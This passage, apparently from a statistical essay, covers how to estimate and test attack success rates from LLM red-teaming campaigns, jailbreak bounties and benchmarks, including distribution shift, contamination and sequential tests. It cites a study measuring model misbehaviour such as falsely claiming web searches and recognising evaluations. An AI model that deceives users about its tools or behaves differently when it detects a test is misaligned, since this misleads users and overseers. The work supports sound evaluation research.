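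Tava tested learning and patching together by retraining the defender on successful attacks after every second attacker update. Between the 7th and 12th updates, the attacker facing this changing defender mostly did 3 to 11 points worse than the attacker in the other run, which faced a fixed defender. By the last four updates the two attackers were about level, at 57% to 65% and 51% to 67%. Attacks that resembled earlier successes kept their advantage after a defender update, so this experiment gives no clear sign of the negative dependence one might expect from patching. However, each defender update was small, and a developer's real fix might have a larger effect.

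When attackers and defenders both improve, the attack success rate can stay nearly constant because the effects cancel. An evaluator who sees a nearly constant rate should still ask whether the system changed during the campaign, because the next attackers may succeed far more often if they have the same skills but face an unpatched copy.

### From easy ideas to hard ones

Attackers often begin with obvious ideas, as did the team that wrote 300 items of rising difficulty. Competition organisers deliberately put easy tasks first. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task but only about 34% solved the final one, so using the first task's success rate to predict the last's would have given a large overestimate.

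A success rate could fall because later tasks are harder or because defenders patched the system after an earlier success. A task's difficulty doesn't depend on what happened earlier. So when the evaluator reruns the list in its original order on the unpatched system, the rate will fall again if harder tasks caused the drop, but not if a patch did.

Practice may partly hide the increase in difficulty. Players who reached the contest's final task had usually worked on other tasks first, so newcomers might have done worse than 34% on it.

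### Stopping at the first success

Many testers stop working on a request as soon as an attack succeeds. If 1 marks a success and 0 a failure, their records can be 1, 01 or 001, but never 100. The recorded outcomes are therefore not exchangeable, even if the attempts would have been i.i.d. had the testers continued.

A Bayesian analysis of the success rate p can ignore a tester's rule of stopping at the first success. If that success comes on the 20th attempt, the probability of the record is p(1 − p)^19. If the tester had instead planned 20 attempts and got one success in any position, the probability would be 20p(1 − p)^19. The extra factor of 20 does not depend on p, so it cancels out of the posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, the chance of success on a further attempt is 2/22, or 9.1%, in both cases.

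This works only if the decision to stop depends on the recorded outcomes or on something that carries no information about p, such as running out of time. It fails if the tester quits after hearing that the developer has fixed the weakness, or if testers submit their records only when they succeed and the evaluator does not account for the missing ones.

The raw success rate is biased even when every record is available. If the tester stops at the first success, on attempt N, the average value of 1/N is

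−p × ln(p) / (1 − p).

For a true rate of 10% this gives the 26% mentioned earlier, and for a true rate of 1% it gives 4.7%. To avoid the bias, a tester can continue until the r-th success, with r at least 2, and report

(r − 1)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts. The last attempt is always a success, so it is left out. Exchangeability makes the other r − 1 successes equally likely to fall anywhere among the first n − 1 attempts. The formula is therefore the probability, given n, that the first attempt succeeded, and its average over all possible values of n is p.

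Stopping at the first success can also push an estimate down. In the earlier example, half the requests have a success rate of 10% and half a rate of 0.1%. If testers work on each request until they succeed, they need an average of 10 attempts for the first kind and 1,000 for the second. The hard requests therefore take up nearly all the attempts, and total successes divided by total attempts comes to about 2 in 1,010, or 0.2%, although the average rate across requests is 5.05%.

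Real records show the same imbalance. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges on Crucible, a public platform. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The hardest challenge, with a success rate of 0.03%, drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Without that challenge, the overall success rate would have been about 2.6%.

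*IH-Challenge* reports a test in which human red-teamers made an average of 32.8 attempts on each of 271 tasks. Against one model, their success rate was 36.2% per task and 1.5% per attempt. If each solved task had exactly one success, only 1.1% of all attempts would have succeeded. The 1.5% figure may be higher because it averages the tasks' separate rates, which gives extra weight to early successes, or because some people succeeded more than once on a task.

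A single waiting time also gives little information about the underlying rate. The Decoder (2025) reports that in a public test of an Anthropic defence, someone first got through all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. If each message had the same independent chance of completing the challenge, the 95% interval for that chance would be about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 81,000. But the messages were not interchangeable, because a participant had to succeed on several levels and could learn along the way.

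Measuring effort in hours instead of messages adds uncertainty to any rate when the hours are estimated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in an earlier Anthropic bounty worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

### Publishing only the successful attacks

A tester who stops at the first success still reports the earlier failures, but one who publishes only successful attacks omits them. Twelve successes in 400 attempts and twelve in 40,000 then produce the same list of twelve 1s. Without some information about the number of attempts, the list shows almost nothing about the success rate except that it is above zero.

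Collections of successful attacks can still help evaluators compare systems. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once in the competition. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% for all competition attempts on that model. On Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%. The higher rates come from attacks selected because they had already succeeded, so they do not estimate the success rate of new attempts. Many of the attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had first beaten, as we would expect if some of the original successes were partly luck.

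Developers can select in the opposite direction. Suppose attacks on a system succeed 1% of the time, and the developer runs three separate batches of 100 attempts. Each batch has a 37% chance of containing no successes, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one batch contains none. The developer could then publish only that batch and truthfully report 0 successes in 100 attempts.

### Success rates that change over time

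An evaluator who knows the order of the attempts can include it in the model. One common choice lets the log-odds of success change steadily:

log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = a + b × t,

where p_t is the success rate at time t, a sets the starting level and b the rate of change. Given a and b, the outcomes are independent but not identically distributed.

The right measure of time depends on why the success rate changes. If attackers learn from their own experience, t can be the number of attempts each attacker has already made. If attackers share what they find, calendar time may fit better. For patches, the evaluator can give each version of the system its own success rate and treat attempts as exchangeable within a version.

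Estimating a trend takes many successes. In the example where the rate rises from 1% to 5%, typical data from the 400 attempts would suggest that the odds of success rose about fourfold, but the 95% interval would run roughly from a halving to a thirtyfold rise. Twelve successes are too few to establish that the rate rose at all. Even a precise estimate of past improvement would not show whether the improvement will continue.

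### Markov exchangeability

When each outcome affects the next but there is no long-term trend, a weaker form of exchangeability may apply. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) require equal probability only for records that start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each transition. For records of failures and successes, the transitions are failure to failure, failure to success, success to failure and success to success. This condition is now often called *Markov exchangeability*, which distinguishes it from partial exchangeability between families.

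The records 00110 and 01100, for example, both start with a failure and contain each of the four transitions once, so they must be equally probable. The record 01010 also has two successes, but its transitions are different, so its probability may differ. Under ordinary exchangeability, all three records would be equally probable.

A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its starting state, is Markov exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains. For 0/1 outcomes, the single unknown success rate in de Finetti's theorem becomes two rates, one for attempts that follow a failure and one for attempts that follow a success. Reusing a successful attack could raise the second rate, and a temporary block after each success could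 lower it.

*On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (Di Cecco, 2009) describes a more intuitive version that de Finetti had suggested. This version groups attempts by whether the previous attempt failed or succeeded, and treats the attempts within each group as exchangeable. The two definitions agree for infinite recurrent processes but can differ for finite records.

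For predictions, the counts of transitions replace the count of successes. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that the forecast depends on the record only through its starting state and these counts. Suppose 12 of 400 attempts succeed, and the first and last both fail. With uniform priors for the two rates, we can apply Laplace's rule of succession to each family separately:

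| Arrangement of the 12 successes | Chance of success after a failure | Chance of success after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Five come directly after another success | 2.1% | 43% |
| None comes directly after another success | 3.3% | 7.1% |

Under ordinary exchangeability, the forecast would be 3.2% in all four cases. The 7.1% forecast depends heavily on the uniform prior, because only 12 attempts followed a success and all of them failed.

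*A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) proves an approximate version of the theorem for finite records. If a Markov exchangeable record is also stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on when observation starts, a short run of consecutive outcomes within it is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

Lasting changes are harder to fit into this framework. An attacker who always fails exactly ten times and then succeeds forever produces a Markov exchangeable process, since no other order has the same starting state and transition counts. But the process is not a mixture of Markov chains, because a Markov chain has no memory of how many failures have occurred and could not switch at exactly the eleventh attempt every time. The theorem does not apply because the attacker never returns to failing.

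Permanent patches raise a similar difficulty. If the state includes the system's version and the developer keeps releasing new versions, the process visits each state only finitely many times. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) settled Diaconis and Freedman's conjecture about such processes. Evaluators still have to decide how one version's success rate relates to the next version's, because they cannot tell from old transition counts alone how well a new patch will work.

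## Future attacks and questions from a different distribution

A red-team campaign's success rate can be a poor guide to later attacks, even if the campaign's attempts are exchangeable with each other. To predict new outcomes from old ones, an evaluator has to assume that the old and new outcomes together form one exchangeable sequence.

Suppose attacks of type A succeed 1% of the time and attacks of type B succeed 10% of the time. Testers choose the type of each attempt at random, with an 80% chance of A. Their attempts are i.i.d. with a success rate of

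0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Later attackers prefer type B and choose A only 30% of the time. Their attempts are also i.i.d., but the success rate is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%.

Each sequence is exchangeable by itself. Joined together they are not, because every position in an exchangeable sequence has the same chance of success.

A larger test doesn't help. After 1,000 attempts with 28 successes, the binomial interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.8%. After 100,000 attempts it would run from 2.7% to 2.9%, which is further from 7.3%. No check on the old attempts could reveal the problem either, because they are i.i.d.

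### Reweighting to a new mix

An evaluator who recorded the type of each attempt and knows the future mix can correct the estimate. Suppose the 1,000 attempts include 8 successes in 800 attempts of type A and 20 in 200 of type B, and the future mix is 30% A and 70% B. Multiplying each type's success rate by its future share and adding the results gives 7.3%. *Importance weighting* gives the same answer by assigning each A attempt a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each B attempt a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and then taking a weighted average.

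The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the new estimate depends mostly on the 200 attempts of type B. Its margin of error is 2.9 points, about the same as 305 attempts from the future mix would give.

Reweighting works only if outcomes within each type have the same distribution as before and the test included every type that will occur later. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out both requirements for the similar problem of recalibrating automated judges.

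The success rate within a type can change if it depends on a variable the evaluator left out. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose experts succeed 18% of the time with type B and novices 2%, and each group made half of the type B attempts in the test. If only experts use type B in future, the overall rate will be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 18%, or 12.9%, but reweighting by type alone would give 7.3%.

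Reweighting can't handle an attack type that never appeared in the test, because its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 10% of future attacks belong to a new type C and the rest follow the 30/70 mix. The known types contribute 6.6 percentage points to the overall success rate, and type C could add anywhere from 0 to 10, a range the test record doesn't narrow. A hierarchical model could treat C's success rate as another draw from the distribution that produced the rates for A and B, but two rates are too few to estimate that distribution. Attackers may also have adopted type C because it works, so its rate may not come from the same distribution.

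Evaluators can reweight benchmark items in the same way. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a score weighted by the mix of tasks in deployment, and *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. The second paper takes highly variable weights as a sign that the benchmarks are poorly matched, and recommends adding more varied items to the old one.

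Some items should have a weight of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that sets of "harmful" prompts often contain requests that are not harmful. Answering them is not a failure, but it still raises the attack success rate.

### Weighted exchangeability

De Finetti's theorem has a version for sequences whose distribution shifts in a known way. Barber and colleagues call outcomes *weighted exchangeable* when the probability of a record has the form

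P(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁(x₁) × … × λₙ(xₙ) × g(x₁, …, xₙ).

Here g doesn't change when the outcomes are reordered, and λᵢ is a positive function that gives the weights for position i. If the λᵢ are all equal, this is ordinary exchangeability.

In the two-type example, we can treat an attempt's type and verdict together as one outcome. Every past attempt then has a weight of 1. Future attempts have a weight of 0.375 if they are type A and 3.5 if they are type B, whatever the verdict.

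Under a condition on the weights, an infinite weighted exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone drew one distribution P and then drew each outcome independently from P reweighted by λᵢ. For outcomes of 0 and 1, there is still a single unknown rate p, and the odds of success at position i are

pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) = [λᵢ(1)/λᵢ(0)] × p/(1 − p).

For such outcomes, this representation is guaranteed exactly when the sum over all positions of

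min(λᵢ(0), λᵢ(1)) / max(λᵢ(0), λᵢ(1))

is infinite, a result that Steffen Lauritzen proved in 1988. A single change between testing and use meets the condition, because the ratio takes only two values and the sum grows forever. A steady trend in the log-odds does not. If the odds of success double with every attempt, the ratio eventually halves each time and the sum is finite. Later attempts are then almost certain to succeed, so they provide hardly any information about p.

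Barber and colleagues give an example with the trend reversed, where λᵢ(0) = 1 and λᵢ(1) = 2^(−i). A sequence with exactly one success, which falls at position i with probability 2^(−i), is weighted exchangeable. But if outcomes are independent and their odds of success shrink this fast, there is always some chance of no success or of several, so no mixture of such sequences can guarantee exactly one.

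In *Finite and Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences*, Tang (2023) bounds the error of this representation for finite lists. One of the bounds reduces to Diaconis and Freedman's when the weights are constant and gets worse as the weights become more uneven.

The theorem takes the weights as given. To choose them, an evaluator needs information about future attackers or users that past outcomes alone don't provide.

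### How much coverage a prediction interval can lose

*Conformal prediction* constructs prediction intervals by relying only on exchangeability. Suppose an evaluator has the attack success rates from 19 campaigns and predicts that the next campaign's rate will not exceed the highest of them. If all 20 rates are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the prediction is right, called the interval's *coverage*, is at least 95%.

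*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far coverage can fall when the results are not exchangeable. Let Z be the sequence of n past results followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with past result i and the new result swapped. Each past result has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Then

loss of coverage ≤ [w₁ d(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙ d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

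where d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The bound holds for any joint distribution, and it is zero if the results are exchangeable.

For independent results, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of past result i and the new result. If every dᵢ is 0.1 and all 19 campaigns have a weight of 1, the loss of coverage is at most 19 × 0.19/20, or about 18 percentage points. The guaranteed coverage then falls from 95% to about 77%. This is the worst case, so actual coverage may be higher.

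Giving older results less weight can help when conditions drift. Suppose there are 99 past campaigns, and dᵢ is 0.005 for the latest, 0.010 for the one before, and so on. The table compares two choices of weights.

| Campaigns with a weight of 1 | Upper limit for the next rate | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 | 95th lowest of the 99 rates | 41 points | 54% |
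| Latest 19 only | Highest of the 19 rates | 9 points | 86% |

The evaluator can't discard much more than this. If the weights add up to less than 19, a nominal 95% limit becomes infinite, or 100% for a success rate, which is valid but rules nothing out.

The evaluator must choose the weights without looking at the results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests higher weights for more recent data, and Barber and colleagues think a rough idea of how conditions are changing is usually enough to choose them. Calculating the guaranteed coverage is harder because it requires an upper limit on the distances, and nobody can measure the distance to a distribution they have not yet sampled. If next year's attackers use an entirely new method, dᵢ could be close to 1, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

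The bound can be much tighter when the distances compare only the numbers the method uses. In the two-type example, the distance between a past and a future attempt is 0.5 if the data include the attack type, but 0.045 if they include only the verdicts.

### Stronger attackers

Attackers get better tools over time, so a system may face stronger attackers after release than in testing. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers to measure the effect of attacker strength. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, and counted a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. For each pair, they used the most successful of four attack methods.

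Their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores, the *capability gap* is

δ = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t)).

For most targets, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with δ, so the success rate itself followed an S-shaped curve. Their median line across targets is

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79,

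where ASR is the share of requests that succeed. The table applies this formula to a target that scores 50%.

| Attacker's score | Share of requests that succeed | Odds, relative to an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 16% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 31% | 1 |
| 62% | 51% | 2.3 |

The last column gives the ratio λ(1)/λ(0) to use in weighted exchangeability if future attackers differed from the testers only in capability. An evaluator who tested with the middle attacker but expected future attacks from the strongest could multiply the odds by 2.3.

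This is a rough correction, because targets varied widely around the median line. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, possibly because of their safety training. But the curve for one family of open models closely matched the results on newer commercial models that were not used to fit it. When the target was far more capable than the attacker (δ below −3.5), at most 20% of requests succeeded.

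If an attacker's skill stays fixed while targets improve, the formula predicts a falling success rate. Panfilov and colleagues forecast such a decline for human red-teamers. However, they represent a human by an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and they acknowledge that people can use what they discover in one request in another, in ways their four methods don't capture. A human team's low success rate against a new model is therefore weak evidence about later attacks by stronger models.

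### Items chosen because earlier models failed them

Benchmark builders often discard questions that current models answer easily. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that this selection lowers models' scores in general, and lowers them more when a stronger model does the selecting. In its experiments with two existing datasets, the selecting model's scores fell disproportionately.

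Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, provide enough detail to separate these effects. They had a language model draft questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and 2,665 of these passed their quality checks. They kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. A model that was not among the seven scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions but 59.0% on those they kept, so it must have answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly.

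For models inside the group, the selection had an additional effect. Huang and colleagues repeated the selection with one model left out at a time, which makes it possible to calculate what each model lost by taking part:

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Questions selected by the other six | Published questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
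| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

Llama lost the last six points because the published set includes 191 questions that it alone got wrong. A new model of the same ability would not have this disadvantage.

Selection changed the ranking very little. In the left-out comparisons, six models kept their order from the full set, except for two that were almost tied. So selected items can be useful for comparing models even when they are unsuitable for estimating an absolute success rate. But the items may not stay difficult. The seven original models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published questions, but within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%.

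### Test items in the training data

A benchmark item that leaks into a model's training data is no longer exchangeable with a new question, because the model may have memorized the answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and found that 27.7% of MMLU's items and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's were contaminated.

*CoEval* (2026) shows the effect in a deliberate leak. After training on 200 public science questions, a small model scored 100% on them, compared with 84.5% for a much stronger model. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and the stronger one 81%. Memorisation explains only part of the small model's 26-point drop. Before the leak, it had already scored about 10 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones, which suggests that the fresh questions were harder. The remaining 16 points are a better estimate of the leak's effect.

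Using only items that did not leak may not avoid the problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on duplicates, including reworded versions, of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves. When reworded duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

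The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. For MuSR this is weak evidence, because the model scored close to random guessing on the comparison benchmark before and after training. Still, the results show how comparing the seen and unseen halves of a benchmark can mislead. The halves may have the same success rate, and so appear exchangeable, while both are easier for the model than other questions that require the same skill.

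New items written with the original procedure provide a better check. For image classifiers, *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) says that accuracy on two long-used benchmarks was closely related to accuracy on new test sets that researchers built the same way. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but researchers have attributed the drop to small differences between the old and new images, not to overuse of the old benchmarks. Contamination is a larger risk for language models because they train on so much of the internet.

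### Updated systems and real traffic

A developer may also change the system after testing. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of question. The old version gets 70% of each kind right, and the new version gets 80% of the first and 60% of the second. Both score 70%, but if 90% of users' questions are of the second kind, accuracy in use falls from 70% to 62%. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) therefore compares versions of commercial models item by item. Its 900 items come from benchmarks where the models' answers often vary, so the share of items whose results change is probably higher than on an ordinary benchmark.

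The most direct evidence on how test results carry over to deployment comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026). They took random conversations with an existing model, removed the last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and later compared these rates with those in real use.

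They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which OpenAI had selected because they led earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predictions from random conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time. Predictions from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, although the comparison covers at most 27 cases.

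Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for using a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2.

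They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the environments had matched, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Reweighting the conversations could not have corrected the larger errors, because the model behaved differently in the two environments even when the conversation was the same.

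A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the same study, a language model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Old conversations are therefore still useful for estimating common kinds of misbehaviour.

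Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures seem likely and then reweighting the results. That would make rare failures easier to measure, but only for kinds of conversation that users have already had.

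## Testing a record for exchangeability

An evaluator judges whether attempts are exchangeable mostly by how they arose, but the results can also provide evidence against exchangeability. If the outcomes were exchangeable, every ordering of the observed successes and failures was equally probable, so an unusually strong pattern in the order is evidence that order mattered.

### The permutation test

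Suppose 400 attempts include 20 successes, with 4 in the first 200 attempts and 16 in the last 200. A permutation test checks whether chance could easily produce such a rise:

1. Choose a statistic that a rise would make large. Here it is the number of successes in the second half, which is 16.
2. Shuffle the 400 outcomes at random and calculate the statistic again.
3. Repeat this many times, say 9,999.
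4. Count the shuffles in which the statistic is at least 16.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the outcomes are exchangeable. The test estimates it as

(1 + number of shuffles that reach 16) / (1 + number of shuffles).

About 49 of the 9,999 shuffles should reach 16. The actual record is also one of the orderings, so we add one to both counts, which gives a p-value of about 50/10,000, or 0.005. Adding one also means the p-value can never be zero. With only 99 shuffles, it could not fall below 0.01.

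Of all the ways to place 20 successes among 400 positions, 0.49% put 16 or more in the second half, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0049. An evaluator who would have found a fall in successes equally interesting should double it.

The evaluator has to choose the statistic before looking at the results. Someone who searches for the most striking place to split the record must run the same search on every shuffle, because shuffled records also have a most striking split. Different suspicions call for different statistics:

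| Suspected departure | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The success rate rises or falls over time | Average position of the successes in the record |
| Successes come in runs | Number of successes directly after another success |
| Writers or attackers differ | Squared gap between each person's success rate and the overall rate, weighted by their number of attempts and added up |
| System versions differ | Success rate after the update minus the rate before it |

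The result can depend heavily on the choice of test statistic. An earlier example had 12 successes in 400 attempts, five of them directly after another success. Shuffling produces five or more such pairs about 4 times in a million. But if the same 12 successes were split evenly between the two halves of the record, a test that compared the halves would find no evidence against exchangeability.

### Shuffling within families

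A shuffle should only swap outcomes that the hypothesis treats as exchangeable. Suppose a novice made the first 200 attempts in the example and an expert made the last 200. Shuffling the whole record gives a p-value of 0.005, but the evaluator may never have claimed that a novice's attempts were exchangeable with an expert's. If the claim is partial exchangeability, the evaluator must shuffle each person's outcomes separately. The evaluator can then count the successes in the second half of each person's attempts and use the total as the statistic. A low p-value would suggest that at least one of them improved with practice, or that the system changed.

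Families also matter when an evaluator compares two groups of items. Suppose two writers each produce 10 templates with 20 items per template, and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. Shuffling the 400 items individually breaks up the templates, so the shuffled records have too little variation between writers. Even if the writers do not differ, an evaluator using a nominal 5% test would find a significant difference about 45% of the time. The evaluator should shuffle whole templates between the writers.

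Having few families limits what the test can find. Six templates can be divided between two writers, three each, in only 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, however many items each template contains. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies the same principle to tests for leaked benchmark items. It counts each cluster of items from one source as one independent unit, and never counts near-duplicates or repeated responses separately.

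### Tests that allow an evaluator to look at any time

Evaluators often check a red-team campaign's results while it is still running. If they apply an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14% chance of falsely rejecting exchangeability. Sequential tests avoid this problem by measuring evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against exchangeability.

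*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews one such method, the *conformal test martingale*. A martingale is the capital of a gambler who makes only fair bets. After each attempt, the tester calculates a p-value that ranks how strange the new outcome is among all the outcomes so far, breaking ties at random. The tester bets against the p-values being independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the outcomes were exchangeable.

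Suppose the tester ranks successes as stranger than failures, and attempt 201 succeeds after 4 successes in the first 200. The new success ties with the other four as the strangest of the 201 outcomes, so its p-value falls at random between 0 and 5/201, or about 0.025. A failure would tie with the other failures and give a p-value between 4/201, or about 0.02, and 1. Before the attempt, the tester might place a bet that triples the capital if the p-value is below 0.05 and otherwise reduces it by about 10.5%. This bet is fair under exchangeability, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 is about 1. If the success rate has risen to 8%, the p-value falls below 0.05 about 11% of the time on this attempt, and the bet is profitable on average.

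If the outcomes are exchangeable, the capital has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value (Ville's inequality). The tester can therefore check the capital after every attempt and reject exchangeability when it reaches 20 times its starting value, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This guarantee holds for any measure of strangeness and any fair betting strategy chosen in advance, but with a poor choice the tester may never win anything.

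In Vovk's main example, the observations are 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order. The capital, which starts at 1, grew to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ on these images but fell to 0.014 on a shuffled copy.

A tester who bets directly on the next outcome can neither win nor lose if the bet must be fair at every constant success rate. Suppose the bet multiplies the capital by a after a success and by b after a failure. Fairness at success rate p requires p × a + (1 − p) × b = 1, and this holds for every p only if a and b are both 1. Conformal tests avoid this problem because the tester bets on randomised p-values without using the full record of outcomes.

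Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, found another solution for 0/1 records. Their tester bets separately against every constant success rate and counts only the smallest of the resulting capitals. The result is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever time the tester stops, provided that the sequence is infinitely exchangeable. Its value is

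average probability of the record under Markov chains / highest probability of the record under any constant success rate.

The numerator of the e-process averages over all possible pairs of success rates for a Markov chain, so the e-process tends to grow when the chance of success depends on the previous outcome. The tester rejects exchangeability at the 5% level when the e-process reaches 20.

The next table applies the formula to three 400-attempt records that begin and end with a failure, and compares the results with those of a permutation test for runs.

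| Record | Permutation p-value for runs | Final value of the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 12 successes, five directly after another | 0.000004 | 206 |
| 12 successes, none directly after another | 1 | 0.005 |
| 4 successes in the first half and 16 in the second, one directly after another | 0.63 | 0.004 |

The e-process easily passes the threshold of 20 on the first record. It does not on the third, because a bet on runs is poorly suited to detecting a modest change in the success rate, although comparing that record's two halves gives a p-value of 0.005. The same e-process can detect a larger change with more data. When Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 outcomes with a success rate of 10% followed by 5,000 with a rate of 40%, the e-process rose above 10²⁰.

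#### When the evidence counts

If the sequence in that simulation continued at 40%, the e-process would eventually fall back towards zero. A tester who had planned to stop when it reached 20 could still reject exchangeability, since the value reached 20 and the rule was fixed in advance. But a tester who kept going cannot report the earlier peak as the strength of the evidence, because the guarantee applies only to the value at the time of stopping. Ramdas and colleagues describe an adjustment that allows the peak to count after reducing it, which would turn a peak of 206 into about 5.

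Capital also shrinks while outcomes are exchangeable, so a test that has run for months may respond slowly to a change. For monitoring, Vovk discusses the CUSUM procedure, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any point after the previous alarm. His example is attacks on a computer system, where a new kind of attack ends a period of stable behaviour. CUSUM has a weaker guarantee because false alarms will keep occurring even if nothing changes, though the first comes after at least c observations on average.

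### What a test cannot show

No test on a single record can distinguish i.i.d. outcomes from a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and Ramdas and colleagues call testing one against the other "futile". In the earlier two-version example, the testers' record is an i.i.d. sequence whichever version they have. Suppose a test rejects i.i.d. records at most 5% of the time, whatever the success rate. It will also reject records from the mixture at most 5% of the time, because its rejection rate on the mixture is an average of its rates on the two versions.

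A permutation test also cannot establish extendibility, meaning that a finite exchangeable list could be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. The test takes the total number of successes as given and examines only their order, but extendibility depends on how that total would vary between lists, and one list supplies only one total. If an evaluator suspects before seeing the results that a curator fixed the total at 5,000 correct out of 10,000, finding exactly 5,000 is good evidence for the suspicion, because that total has a probability of at most 0.8% in any infinite exchangeable sequence. For 50 out of 100 the limit is 8%, so the evidence is weaker. No total can prove that a list is extendible, because a curator could have fixed any total in advance.

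In their analysis of MMLU, Lin and colleagues say that their checks, including the split-half correlations, "are not formal tests of infinite extendibility". They also note that one run cannot show the correlation between two particular questions, since each model answers each question only once.

A test may fail to reject exchangeability only because its *power*, the probability of detecting a real departure, is low. In the earlier example where the success rate rises from 1% to 5% over 400 attempts, a typical record has 4 successes in the first half and 8 in the second, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.19. Among records with 12 successes, comparing the halves at the 5% level would detect this fivefold rise only about 18% of the time. Testing the average position of the successes instead would raise the power to a little over a third. An evaluator can estimate power before a campaign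 by simulating records with the smallest change that would matter and running the planned test on them.

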